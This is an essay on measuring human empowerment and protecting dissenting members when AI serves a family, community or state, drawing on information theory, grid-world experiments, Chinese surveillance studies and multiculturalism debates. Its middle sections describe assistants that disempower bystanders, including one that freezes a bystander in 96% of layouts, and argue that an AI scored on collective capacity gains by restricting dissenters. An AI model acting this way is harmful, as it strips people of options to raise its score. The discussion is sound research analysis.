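# Exit rights and dissenting members when an AI empowers families, communities or nations

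## What it means to empower a group and to empower its members

A household can share an AI assistant that runs its budget and calendar, a religious community can use one to manage its farms and schools, and a government can use AI to plan and administer a whole country. If the system works well, the group can do more than before, but some members will disagree with what the group does. A daughter may refuse the marriage her parents have in mind, or a citizen may oppose a war that her country is now able to fight. Exit rights are the rights of such people to leave. They are part of the larger question of whether each member can keep a minimum of power of her own while the group grows stronger.

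Since the mid-2000s, AI researchers have looked for ways to measure the power of an agent (a person, animal or machine that acts), and some now propose AI systems designed to raise that measure for humans. Political philosophers have argued for much longer about how far a liberal state should let families, churches and peoples rule their own members. Few people have combined these two lines of work, and there is little research on AI systems that serve a group against its own dissenters. Much of what can be said about such systems is therefore inferred from political theory.

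### How to count power

Empowerment is the range of outcomes that a person or group can bring about by its own choices, whatever it wants. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it is better to have the option. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to leaving a community, in which two agents sit in two locked rooms and only one has a key. The one with the key has more power, even if she never opens the door. By the same reasoning, a woman who stays in her community but could leave has more power than a neighbour who lives the same life but could not leave.

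Empowerment is measured in bits. Someone who can secure any one of $k$ outcomes has $\log_2 k$ bits, so one possible outcome gives 0 bits, two give 1, four give 2, and each further bit doubles the number of outcomes. The logarithm makes independent choices add up. For example, a free choice among 4 dinners (2 bits) and among 8 films (3 bits) gives 32 possible evenings, which is 5 bits. The logarithm also means that someone who goes from 1,000 outcomes to 500 loses one bit, as does someone who goes from two to one, although the first will hardly notice and the second has no choice left.

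Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005 in *Empowerment*. They treated an agent's actions as a message and its later sensor readings as the signal that arrives. They defined empowerment as the capacity of that channel, $\max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$, which is the largest number of bits that the later readings $S$ can carry about the actions $A$, over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. Empowerment is zero when nothing the agent does makes a difference it can perceive.

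There are no goals in this definition. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, put them in. They start from a list of goals that a person might conceivably have, and for each goal $g$ they estimate the probability $C_g$ that she would reach it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her power is then

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta},$$

where $\zeta$ is a number above 1 that favours reliable options over uncertain ones. If she can reach $k$ goals for certain, the result is $\log_2 k$ bits, the same count as before. Heitzig and Potham consider $\zeta = 2$ a natural choice. Under that setting, someone who can pick between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone who can only pick between two coin tosses, with four different prizes at stake, would get each prize half the time if she tried for it, and $4 \times (1/2)^2 = 1$, which comes to zero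 bits. For dissenters this seems the right way to count. An escape route that works every second time enters the sum as a quarter of an escape route.

A person can have a lot of influence over her surroundings and still be unable to reach her goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a small world in which a robot can serve a human in two ways over three time steps. In the first, the robot switches on a board with seven toggles and blocks everything else. At each step the human can flip one toggle or leave them all alone, which gives her 8 options per step, 512 possible histories and 9 bits of influence, but she cannot reach any of her four goals. In the second, the robot freezes the board and lets her pursue the goals. Her influence drops to about 3.7 bits, but she can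 attain any of the four goals for certain, which is 2 bits on the goal-based count. A robot that maximises her influence would choose the first option.

This is a mathematical construction, not an experiment with people, but it is easy to think of communities that resemble it. A member may have a say every week in the menu, the hymns and the cleaning rota, but none in whom she marries. The goal-based count therefore suits the question of dissent better, although somebody has to write the list of goals. The AI does not need to know what a particular member wants, which helps a member whose wishes the group condemns, but the list must include "live somewhere else". Heitzig and Potham warn that developers could end up with convenient but inaccurate sets of goals.

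### What a group can do together

A group's collective capacity is the range of outcomes it can bring about when it acts as one under its own way of deciding. This capacity can rise while a member's power falls, even in a simple case with two people and a bank account.

Ruth and Sam each have savings that will buy any one of four things, so each has a capacity of 2 bits. Together they can bring about 16 combinations, or 4 bits. If they pool the money, they can still buy any of those combinations, or they can buy any one of 16 larger things, such as a car or a year abroad, that neither could afford before. They now have 32 possible outcomes, a collective capacity of 5 bits. But if the bank requires only Sam's signature, Sam's capacity rises from 2 bits to 5, while Ruth's falls from 2 bits to zero as far as this money is concerned.

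Adding up the two partners' bits would not reveal the problem, because the sum has risen too, from 4 to 5. (Heitzig and Potham combine people's power by a formula that gives more weight to those who have least.) A contract that let either partner withdraw their own half at any time would help. Ruth could again buy any of her four things without asking, so she would have her 2 bits back, and when the two agreed, the account would still buy everything it bought before. Sam would lose his power over Ruth's half. He could no longer count on the larger purchases without her consent, and what he could secure alone would shrink to 2 bits.

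One member of a group can come to dominate another without malice. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) simulated pairs of agents tied together by a tendon, each acting only to increase its own empowerment. Each agent's actions interfered with the other, reducing the other's capacity to steer its own future. When the two were about equally strong, they cooperated. When one was stronger, a dominance hierarchy appeared, although nobody had programmed the agents to seek dominance. In this setting, unequal strength and a physical tie were enough to produce dominance, but the agents are simple mechanical models, so the result is little evidence of how often this happens among people.

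Whether the extra money in the joint account makes up for Ruth's loss depends on whom the power is for. In the capability approach, associated with the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, the measure of a just society is what people can do and be if they so choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* contrasts such real freedoms with merely formal rights. In LibreTexts' *Collective capabilities*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns separates capabilities that require help from others from those that require a group to act, which people often confuse. Learning a foreign language requires only help from others. Winning the vote for people who lack it requires a group, as the first women's movement and the anti-apartheid movement show, so she accepts the term "collective capability" for it. But she insists that individual persons enjoy what the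 group has won, and therefore treats collective capabilities as a subset of personal ones. *Individualism and the Capability Approach*, a chapter on the same debate, likewise calls for an account of capabilities that no single person could achieve, while taking the individual as the only unit of moral concern.

On this view, only Sam enjoys Ruth's share of the joint account. By contrast, the dissertation *Human Capabilities and Collectivist Justice* argues that the individualism of the capability approach is a provincial kind of liberalism, and that groups deserve more deference in running their own affairs, even if individuals lose some freedom. Someone who agrees could count a rise in collective capacity as a good in itself and accept some losses like Ruth's in exchange.

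Heitzig and Potham take the individualist view. One of their axioms makes total human power depend only on the power of individuals. They mention in a footnote that one could instead define a group's collective power by the goals its members can attain together, but their formula does not use this definition. Both designs are mathematically workable, and the choice between them is a moral one.

### Families, communities and nations

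Ruth and Sam could close the account and part ways. Many group members are in a worse position, and how much worse depends on the kind of group.

| | Family | Community | Nation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people enter | Birth, adoption, marriage | Birth, conversion, moving in, signing up | Birth, descent, naturalisation |
| Who decides | Parents or partners, more by habit than by written rule | Elders, clergy, a board or a members' meeting | Government, parliament and courts, by law |
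| What members depend on it for | A home, food, money, care | Work, friends, schooling, a good name | Legal status, safety, property, public services |
| How they can leave | Moving out or divorce; small children cannot | Resigning, moving away, no longer taking part | Emigration, if another state lets them in |

Most people are born into their families, communities and nations, so they never agreed to the rules by which these groups make decisions. This weakens the argument that a dissenter knew what she was agreeing to. That argument has some force if she joined a religious community as an adult convert, but it doesn't apply to her children.

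The groups are also nested. Someone who leaves a close-knit religious community may also lose her family, and her job if a fellow member employs her. Someone who leaves her country usually keeps her relatives but needs a foreign government's consent to settle elsewhere.

Nations also differ from families and communities in that they command police and courts. A state can stop people from leaving its territory, including its own dissenters. It is also the most obvious protector of dissenters in smaller groups, because it can make a family or community let them go. An AI that makes a state more capable makes it better at both.

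### The member who disagrees

A dissenting member belongs to a group but rejects some of its rules, aims or decisions. Often she wants to stay. Even a liberal group can have dissenters, but their position is hardest in an illiberal community, one that denies its members some of the freedoms a liberal state grants its citizens. Such a community might keep girls out of secondary school or forbid marriage to outsiders.

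A dissenting member can respond in two ways, which the economist Hirschman called exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and the State*. Exit means ending her membership, leaving the group's territory or no longer using its services. Voice means trying to change the group from inside by complaint, argument, vote or protest. Both are part of her empowerment because they are ways to bring about an outcome she prefers, and a group can take away either while its collective capacity keeps rising.

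An individual floor would limit that by guaranteeing each member a minimum of empowerment that gains to others cannot outweigh. Ruth's right to withdraw her half is a floor of 2 bits, and Sam cannot override it by pointing out how much the couple would gain from a bigger purchase. Similarly, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) lists protecting a person's "last" bit of power among the aims of its AI design. A last bit is a choice between two outcomes. Whether that is enough for a decent life depends a great deal on what the two outcomes are, which a count in bits does not show.

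Telling an AI to empower the group does not protect a member who disagrees. An AI that aims only at collective capacity would approve of the joint account with Sam's signature, because 5 bits are more than 4. This follows from the definitions, not from an experiment. In the nearest test, Yang and colleagues trained assistants to serve one user in computer-generated grid worlds shared with a bystander. In 27 to 96 per cent of the worlds, depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant. The study measured empowerment as influence over later states, and its simulated bystanders did not adapt or fight back, whereas people would. It also tested one user and a bystander rather than a group and its members. Still, the share of worlds with a disempowered bystander changed sharply with the assistant's objective, even when the layout stayed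 the same.

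## How a more capable group can leave a dissenting member with less

If an AI system is scored only on what a group can do together, the easiest way to raise the score may be to take options away from a member who disagrees. The argument for this has four premises, and none of them requires the AI or anyone in the group to wish her harm.

1. A group can do more when its members pool their resources, coordinate their actions and behave predictably.
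2. A member who may refuse, withhold her share or leave makes all of this harder.
3. An AI scored only on collective capacity therefore gains by shrinking that member's power to refuse.
4. The AI will do so unless something counts against it.

This is an inference from the definitions of power and older work on voting. Experiments with AI assistants and data from Chinese cities are relevant to parts of it, but nobody seems to have tested the whole argument.

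### What a member's refusal costs the group

The sociologist James Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, measured how much members' ability to refuse a proposal limits a voting group's power to act. If $n$ members each vote yes or no, there are $2^n$ possible patterns of votes. If $w$ of these pass the proposal, the group's power to act is $A = w/2^n$. As Leech (2002) explains in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, only one pattern passes under unanimity, so $A = 2^{-n}$, while half of them pass under simple majority rule. For a group of five, $A$ is 1/32 under unanimity and 1/2 under simple majority rule.

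A member's power to prevent action is the share of passing votes that would fail if she changed her mind. Under unanimity this is 1, because any member can stop anything. Under majority rule among five people it is 3/8, because she is decisive in 6 of the 16 passing votes. A group of five that replaces unanimity with majority rule therefore becomes sixteen times as able to act, while each member loses more than half of her power to stop it. Cancelling just one member's veto doubles the group's power to act, the share of all possible votes that pass, from 1/32 to 1/16. Coleman calculated that the original rules of the United Nations Security Council, where several states hold a veto, left it almost unable to act.

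These figures are based on the assumption that all patterns of votes are equally likely, so they describe the rules, not how people really vote. They also measure the chance that the group acts at all, not its collective capacity, though both rise when a group no longer needs everyone's consent.

Coleman later applied the same reasoning to joining an organisation, such as a union or a church. As Leech explains, someone who joins gains the weight of the combined resources but gives up full control over how the group uses them. Her power through the group is her power inside it multiplied by the group's power in society, where power means the chance of casting the deciding vote. If she would have a power of 0.05 on her own and the group has 0.4, joining increases her power only if she has more than 0.125 inside the group. A dissenter whom the others can always ignore has zero power inside the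 group, so her power through it stays at zero however strong the group becomes.

This voting model does not include predictability, but the goal-based count of power shows why it matters. Suppose a group has eight possible projects, each of which needs all five members. If everyone is reliable, the group has 3 bits. If one member has only a 50% chance of taking part, each project succeeds half the time and counts as a quarter of an outcome, so the total is $8 \times 1/4 = 2$ and the group has 1 bit. Much of this loss comes from the uncertainty. If the member says clearly in advance that she will not take part, the others can plan projects for four.

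### When dissent is worth keeping

A group can learn from a member's refusal, which the claim that refusal lowers collective capacity leaves out. Suppose the one member who objects to a new well knows that the water is bad. If she can block the well, or threatens to leave over it, the others have a reason to listen. If an AI silences her, its estimate of what the community can do will rise, but the community will still have a bad well. The accuracy of that estimate depends on information that comes partly from people who disagree.

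*The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, by Eddie Yang, argues that citizens under repression hide what they think, which leaves less useful information in the data that trains the government's AI. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), quoted the abstract of an earlier version, which reports an experiment with Chinese censorship data in which the AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, considers whether governments could replace the missing information with posts from foreign platforms, but political talk inside China often differs sharply from what people write on Western platforms.

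This gives a group a reason to let members speak, but a weaker reason to let them leave, since the group could in principle protect their right to complain and still stop them from withdrawing their savings. Members probably wouldn't complain honestly under those conditions, especially if the AI that reads their messages also controls their money.

People also tend to contribute more when they want to. A commune that holds a cook's savings can make her cook, but it can hardly make her invent a new dish. How far this protects a dissenter depends on what the group needs from her. The group can take her money or land once and keep it, but it needs her continued cooperation to benefit from her patience with children or her talent for repairing pumps. The argument applies most strongly to members who own something the group wants, and less to those who do something for it, at least until AI can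 do their work as well.

An able AI may also have many ways to help that harm nobody, such as a better crop rotation or a cheaper electricity contract, and it might well take those first. But a system that keeps trying to raise a score will then move on to other options. If restricting the dissenter would add half a bit to the score, it can still do so after the crops and the contract are in order. The harmless options protect her only if they use up the time or money that the restriction would need, or if they make the restriction pointless. So the premise that an AI gains by shrinking her power holds in many cases but not all, and experiments are needed to find out how often.

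### A community of five

In an invented example where the premises do hold, a community of five people can bring about any one of eight outcomes together (3 bits). Each member can secure any one of four outcomes for herself (2 bits), one of which is leaving with her savings. One member disagrees with the community's direction. An AI that manages the community's affairs proposes two plans.

Under Plan A, the community pools all savings and routes everyone's accounts, travel and messages through the group. Under Plan B, it pools only what each member agrees to pool.

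| Power in bits | Today | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group acting as one | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Each of the four who agree | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| The dissenter | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum over the five members | 10 | 12 | 10 |

Plan A beats Plan B on the group's score, by 6 bits to 5. It also wins on the seemingly fairer measure, the sum of the members' own power, by 12 bits to 10, because four people gain one bit each and one person loses two. Requiring that every member have at least 2 bits rules Plan A out. Plan B is then the better choice, since it raises the group's score from 3 bits to 5 and leaves nobody worse off than today.

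To meet the floor, the group has to choose Plan B over Plan A. It then has 32 possible outcomes instead of 64, and each of the four members who agree has four instead of eight. Someone who thinks the dissenter's wishes are unreasonable will find this a lot to give up for one person. The example doesn't show how high a floor should be, because any floor above zero would exclude Plan A.

The sum protects a dissenter even less in a larger group. Suppose one dissenter loses 2 bits and each of the other $n - 1$ members gains $g$ bits. The sum then rises whenever $(n-1)g > 2$. In a group of five, the others must each gain more than half a bit. In a group of 101, they each need to gain only more than a fiftieth of a bit, or about 1.4 per cent more outcomes. In a country of millions, gains too small for anyone to notice would outweigh one citizen's loss of everything they can do, unless the formula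 gives extra weight to those who have least.

The figure of 3 bits for each of the four who agree may also be too high, because their accounts, travel and messages run through the group too. If three of their eight outcomes depend on staying on good terms with the group, each of the four can count on only five, or about 2.3 bits. The sum under Plan A then drops to 9.3, below the 10 of Plan B. An AI that measures members' power while they are all on good terms with the group will miss this dependence, which a member will discover if she changes her mind later.

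In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution about running everything through one system. They expect people with fewer alternatives to rely more on AI agents, which leaves them more exposed when the service is poor or stops. They also argue that the number and quality of agents someone can use will be a source of power, partly because agents will negotiate and compete directly with one another. A dissenter with one cheap assistant would then have less power than a community that runs many good ones. The paper is a conceptual analysis and does not test what happens between a group and a dissenting member.

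### Assistants and bystanders in a grid

Yang and colleagues use grid worlds with one user and one bystander in place of a group and its member. Each grid measures 5 by 5 squares and contains walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal square, and a new goal appears elsewhere when they reach it. The assistant learns by trial and error, and only the user counts towards its score. One version is scored on the user's empowerment over the next three steps. The other infers which goal the user is heading for and is scored on helping the user reach it.

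The researchers compared each trained assistant with one that acts at random in the same world. Let $J_B$ be the bystander's empowerment added up over a run, with later steps counting slightly less. The bystander's loss is

$$D_B = J_B(\text{random assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant}),$$

and the trained assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is above zero. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities, and found disempowerment in the following shares of them.

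| What the assistant can do | Scored on the user's empowerment | Scored on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The definition sets no minimum size for the loss, so a tiny drop counts as much as a total one. If small fluctuations decided most cases, an assistant with no real tendency either way would score near 50 per cent. The figures between 43 and 61 per cent are therefore hard to interpret, though the 96 per cent figure is clear enough. In that case, the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the bystander's movements acted as noise in the assistant's attempts to serve the inferred goal, and that freezing the bystander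 removed that noise.

The experiment gives some support to the hope that a capable AI will find harmless ways to help. When the assistant was scored on the user's empowerment, letting it move any box from anywhere, instead of only boxes next to it, reduced the share of worlds with a disempowered bystander from 56 to 31 per cent. The researchers hypothesise that it then had more ways to help the user and got in the bystander's way less often. With the other score, the same extra ability made almost no difference (61 to 58 per cent).

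The figure of 27 per cent is low because the program assumed, when estimating the user's empowerment, that the bystander moves at random. The assistant had therefore already allowed for the bystander's movements and gained little by stopping them. An AI that manages a real community would presumably predict its members better. It could then detect how much more the group can do when a difficult member stays put, which would again give it a reason to restrain her. This is an inference from how the program works, and Yang and colleagues did not test it.

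Some of the harm came from the assistant doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner, shut in by a box. The assistant could move the box but learns to leave it there, because the user's goal never appears in that corner. A community's AI could treat a dissenter the same way if it helps everyone else with loans, translations and job applications but never helps her, and a ban on restricting members would not cover this.

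Whether the bystander in the corner has suffered a loss depends on the comparison. An assistant that acts at random will sometimes move the box by accident, so the trained one looks harmful beside it. With no assistant, the box would have stayed where it was, so by that comparison she has lost nothing. An individual floor avoids this dispute because it depends only on how much power she has now, regardless of who put the box there.

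Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem that makes the premise "it will do so" more exact. Call an action a trade-off if it raises the user's power and costs the bystander at least $\delta$ bits, both compared with the reference assistant. Let $\eta$ be the number of extra trade-offs the trained assistant makes, with later ones counting less, and let $\varepsilon$ be the most that the bystander can gain from everything else it does. The bystander is sure to lose if

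$$\eta\,\delta > \varepsilon.$$

With five extra trade-offs at 0.4 bits each, the bystander loses 2 bits. If the assistant's other actions give back at most 1.5 bits, the net loss is at least 0.5 bits. Similarly, an AI can leave a dissenter worse off without targeting her if it often picks actions that help the group at her expense and does too little else that is useful to her. An AI that occasionally restricts her might still make her better off overall if it also builds the road she would leave by.

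In a separate trial, Yang and colleagues scored the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 layouts in which a player had to fetch a key before its goal would count. An assistant scored on the user's empowerment alone disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint score raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Under the joint score, the user collected significantly less reward, while the bystander collected more. The researchers add that they know of no right way to weight the two people's empowerment, and that the method becomes impractical with many bystanders because the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

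The joint score helped because there were only two people to add up. In the community of five, the sum favours Plan A.

There appears to be no published experiment in which an assistant serves a whole group and one of its members dissents, and the result could go either way. A dissenter may hold a fifth of the savings, while the bystander in the grid owns nothing that the user needs, so the AI has more reason to limit the dissenter's choices. But she is also part of the group that the AI serves, and the group may need her work.

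### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Earlier real-world evidence comes from governments, although it concerns a narrower kind of AI that human officials chose to buy. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial recognition helps local authorities in China keep unrest down. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government purchase contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between facial-recognition firms and the police or other security agencies.

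When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), it led local security agencies to buy about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests that officials were reacting to it.

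It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because the places that buy the most also have the most protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which officials do not control. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether people in a given place also protest. The researchers could then test whether equally favourable weather for protest led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition.

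A one-standard-deviation increase in police facial recognition AI cut the effect of weather on unrest by a quarter, and combining the AI with cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and neither did AI that banks, hospitals and schools bought, which makes it less likely that unrest fell simply because the prefectures with more AI were better run. A year after buying facial recognition, police forces hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

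The estimate for AI alone is not very precise. It is significant only at the 10 per cent level in the simplest version of the analysis, but at the 5 per cent level when all the controls are included. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not regard AI as the main source of China's political stability.

The study is good evidence that an authority with AI can make refusal rarer, and that resistance prompts it to buy more AI. It is weaker evidence about what dissenters lost, because the researchers counted reported events in a prefecture and did not measure anyone's options. Fewer protests could mean that people were afraid or that the police stopped them on the way. The study also deals with protest, not with leaving. The officials already wanted less unrest, so the study cannot show that an AI would come to restrict people on its own because its score rewards collective capacity.

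Later work shows surveillance AI spreading. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) recorded 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with buyers in 136 countries. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest, and the imports coincided with a wider decline in their political institutions. The pattern did not appear in mature democracies or in trade in other advanced technologies. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) reported that the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network had found that 11 African governments had spent more than 2 billion dollars on AI surveillance. Neither source measures how the systems affected the dissenters they watched.

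Surveillance has not ended protest in China either. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, cites continuing protests over land seizures, unpaid wages and pollution. The movement against COVID lockdowns in 2022 grew for months across the country despite online censorship and surveillance.

Authorities that use a system to predict dissent must set a threshold for raising the alarm. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that a high threshold misses real threats, while a low one leads to the punishment of people who were no threat and provokes a backlash. The community of five under Plan A would face the same problem. If its AI watches everyone's messages for signs of disloyalty, it will sometimes freeze the account of a member who had no plans to leave,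 and that member may then start planning to.

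## Group rights and the minority inside the group

Few liberal states give powers to individuals but not to communities, as someone who dislikes Plan A might propose. Canada has long had special rights for Indigenous peoples, the Québécois and immigrant groups, and India lets religious communities live under their own family law. Such powers protect a group from outsiders, but its leaders can also use them against its members.

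### Why liberals grant rights to groups

After the Second World War, many liberals thought that individual rights would protect minorities well enough. Their model was freedom of religion, because religious groups can survive without special powers where everyone may worship freely. In *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, the Canadian philosopher Kymlicka (1998) argues that individual rights do not adequately protect national minorities, peoples such as the Sami or the Catalans who had their own institutions and territory before they became part of a larger state.

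One of his examples is settlement policy. Suppose 60,000 members of a minority live in a province, and the government encourages 90,000 people from elsewhere to move there. The original inhabitants can still vote, speak and worship, but they now make up 40 per cent of the population and can lose every vote on schools, language and land. The government has violated nobody's individual rights. The settlers can even appeal to a right of their own, as ethnic Russians in the Baltics did when they claimed a human right to move freely within the Soviet Union. To avoid being outvoted in this way, minorities ask for reserved land, long residence requirements before newcomers can vote locally, or schools that teach only in the local language.

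States are not neutral between cultures. Kymlicka notes in *Liberal Theories of Multiculturalism* that American politicians drew state boundaries and timed the admission of new states so that English speakers would be a majority in each. A national minority that asks for control over its schools and official language is asking for powers the majority already uses. Kymlicka therefore thinks the state has to justify denying them to the minority.

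Another argument for cultural rights starts from individual freedom. The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that people need access to a flourishing culture to be able to choose among good lives, and Kymlicka agrees. Halley objects in *Culture Constrains* that defenders of cultural rights describe how culture liberates people but leave out how it constrains them. This is a fair objection for a girl whose culture offers her only one acceptable life. But if culture matters because it widens people's choices, the argument doesn't support a group that uses its powers to narrow them. *The Problem with Liberalism* quotes Kymlicka as saying that liberals can endorse minority rights only if these respect individual freedom.

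### External protections and internal restrictions

Kymlicka therefore separates two kinds of claim. An external protection is a claim against outsiders, such as a limit on who may buy land in the group's territory. An internal restriction is a claim against the group's own members, such as a ban on marrying outside the faith. He supports many external protections and opposes internal restrictions, but he seldom wants the state to suppress those restrictions by force. Zucker (2022) writes in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* that Kymlicka would prohibit clear violations of human rights such as slavery, genocide and mass torture. Otherwise Kymlicka prefers criticism, incentives and support for reformers inside the group, especially when the group is a national minority.

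Kymlicka is stricter when a group wants the state to enforce its decisions. In *Multiculturalism and liberal democracy*, his interview with Peonidis, he discusses religious tribunals for family disputes. He says that people have a right to consult their religious authorities about a divorce, but that the state may refuse to give a ruling legal force unless the tribunal meets standards such as informed consent, due process and non-discrimination.

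The distinction becomes harder to apply when a community's leaders have a capable AI. This is an inference from Kymlicka's argument; he does not discuss it in these works. A farming community might, for example, use an AI to negotiate over its land with a mining company.

| What the AI can do | Used towards the company | Used on members |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a register of land and debts | Prove the community's claim in court | Find out who may be about to sell up and leave |
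| Read and translate messages | Follow the company's letters | Read what a daughter writes to a friend outside |
| Predict what people will accept | Work out the company's highest offer | Work out how little a dissenter will settle for |
| Draft legal arguments | Contest a mining licence | Build a case against a member who broke a rule |

A system that can do everything in the middle column can also do everything in the right-hand column, so approving it as an external protection does not determine how the leaders will treat members. The distinction is between uses of a tool, so any safeguard has to limit those uses. It could specify which of the members' data the AI may read and which instructions it must refuse.

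Some uses of an AI both protect a community from outsiders and restrict its members. For example, an AI might enforce a rule against selling land to outsiders. The rule keeps out a mining company, but it also stops a dissenter from selling her field to pay for a new life elsewhere. The community could reduce this conflict by promising to buy the field from her at the price an outsider would pay.

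### The paradox of multicultural vulnerability

The powers a state grants a vulnerable group for its protection can harm the group's weaker members most. The legal theorist Ayelet Shachar calls this the paradox of multicultural vulnerability.

Family law is her main example. Rules about marriage and descent help determine who belongs to the next generation, so a group that wants to survive has good reason to control them. But Spinner-Halev (2001) explains in *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression, and the State* that giving rights to a group often means giving them to its leaders, who are often men with traditional views. In the systems he discusses, men can always get a divorce but women sometimes cannot, and inheritance law often favours sons. Official recognition can also turn a custom that a woman might have ignored into a law that courts enforce. An AI given to a community could have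 a similar effect, because the people who instruct it will often be those already in charge.

*Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978) is one of two court cases that have become standard tests of what a state should do about minorities inside groups. Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe, but the father of her daughter Audrey did not. The tribe refused to accept Audrey as a member, although it accepted children whose fathers were members and whose mothers were not. Mother and daughter sued. Spinner-Halev reports that the US Supreme Court ruled it had no jurisdiction because membership was for the tribe to decide. The tribe's rule stood, and Shachar complains that the Court left Audrey without a legal remedy.

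The other case comes from India. Shah Bano said that her husband of 44 years, who had taken another wife some years earlier, had thrown her out of his house. She sued him under a criminal law that requires people to support destitute relatives. He responded by divorcing her and claimed that under Muslim law he owed her only three months of support. In 1985 the Indian Supreme Court held that he owed her maintenance until she remarried. The judges added that the Koran sets no time limit on such payments, and they called for a single civil code for all religions.

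Large demonstrations followed across the country. Muslims had suffered in earlier riots, and Hindu activists were demanding that a mosque, the Babri Masjid, become a temple. Many Muslims therefore saw the ruling as part of an attempt to absorb them into Hindu culture. Some Muslim women's organisations supported the ruling, but Parliament passed a law to reverse it. The new law lets Muslim couples choose a secular code instead, but only when they marry, and few do. Spinner-Halev suggests that asking for the secular code may look like distrust of one's future spouse, or even like treachery to other Muslims.

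Martinez lost because the court declined to intervene in the tribe's affairs. The court in Shah Bano's case did intervene, and she won, but the backlash then removed the protection that her case had established for other divorced women. Whether a general rule favored or opposed intervention, one of these cases would count against it.

### Enforcing individual rights inside the group

Liberals disagree about how much to demand of groups, as Parekh describes in *Varied Moral World*. Some writers ask only for basic civility, such as not committing murder or inciting hatred. Chandran Kukathas also wants dissenters to be free to leave, while Kymlicka wants groups to respect liberal freedoms internally. All of these writers are discussing laws and governments, so any conclusion about whom an AI should answer to is an inference from their arguments.

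In essays from the late 1990s, the feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that most minority cultures are patriarchal and that group rights can make matters worse for women. As Zucker describes her position, the state should use legislation, social policy and criminal law to protect vulnerable members. The best argument for this is that a right gives little protection if it depends on the approval of the people it is meant to restrain. Okin later wrote that the state should guarantee basic rights regardless of any democratic vote, even to people who would give them up. The philosopher Brian Barry also wanted the same laws for everyone, with few cultural exemptions, but he would let voluntary associations keep illiberal rules if members could leave without losing too much.

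One objection is that enforcement can harm the women it is supposed to help. Zucker notes that a woman rarely benefits when the state imprisons her relatives, since she may lose her income as well as her family. Okin made an exception for groups that have recently suffered oppression. She argued that the state should take seriously the preference of women in these groups to keep parts of their traditional status, provided they are consulted without intimidation and give good reasons. Zucker replies that this still treats a woman who makes an illiberal choice as a victim until she proves otherwise.

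Spinner-Halev makes a different objection about immigrants, from whom Okin took many of her examples. Kymlicka's theory gives immigrants few special rights, and immigrant parents who restrict their daughters mostly rely on the same privacy that other families have. Spinner-Halev also cites Laurie Olsen's study of a Californian high school, in which almost all the young immigrant women said they would be less strict with their own daughters. He worries more about conservative religious groups, which have the schools, camps and churches to shield children from outside influence. A capable AI could give a small immigrant community similar means by supplying tutors, news and entertainment on the leaders' terms, and his optimism about immigrant daughters might no longer be justified.

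On Okin's view, an AI should answer to members before leaders wherever basic rights are at stake. It would refuse to help arrange a marriage that the bride rejects, even if most of the community wanted it. It might also have to refuse to help her sign away her legal equality in a marriage she does want. An individual floor would interfere less, because it would let her accept an unequal arrangement as long as she kept the power to leave.

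### Dividing authority between the group and the state

Shachar argues that members should not have to choose between accepting all of a group's rules and leaving it. She proposes "joint governance," in which the group and the state each have authority over different parts of the same dispute, so a member who gets nothing from one can turn to the other.

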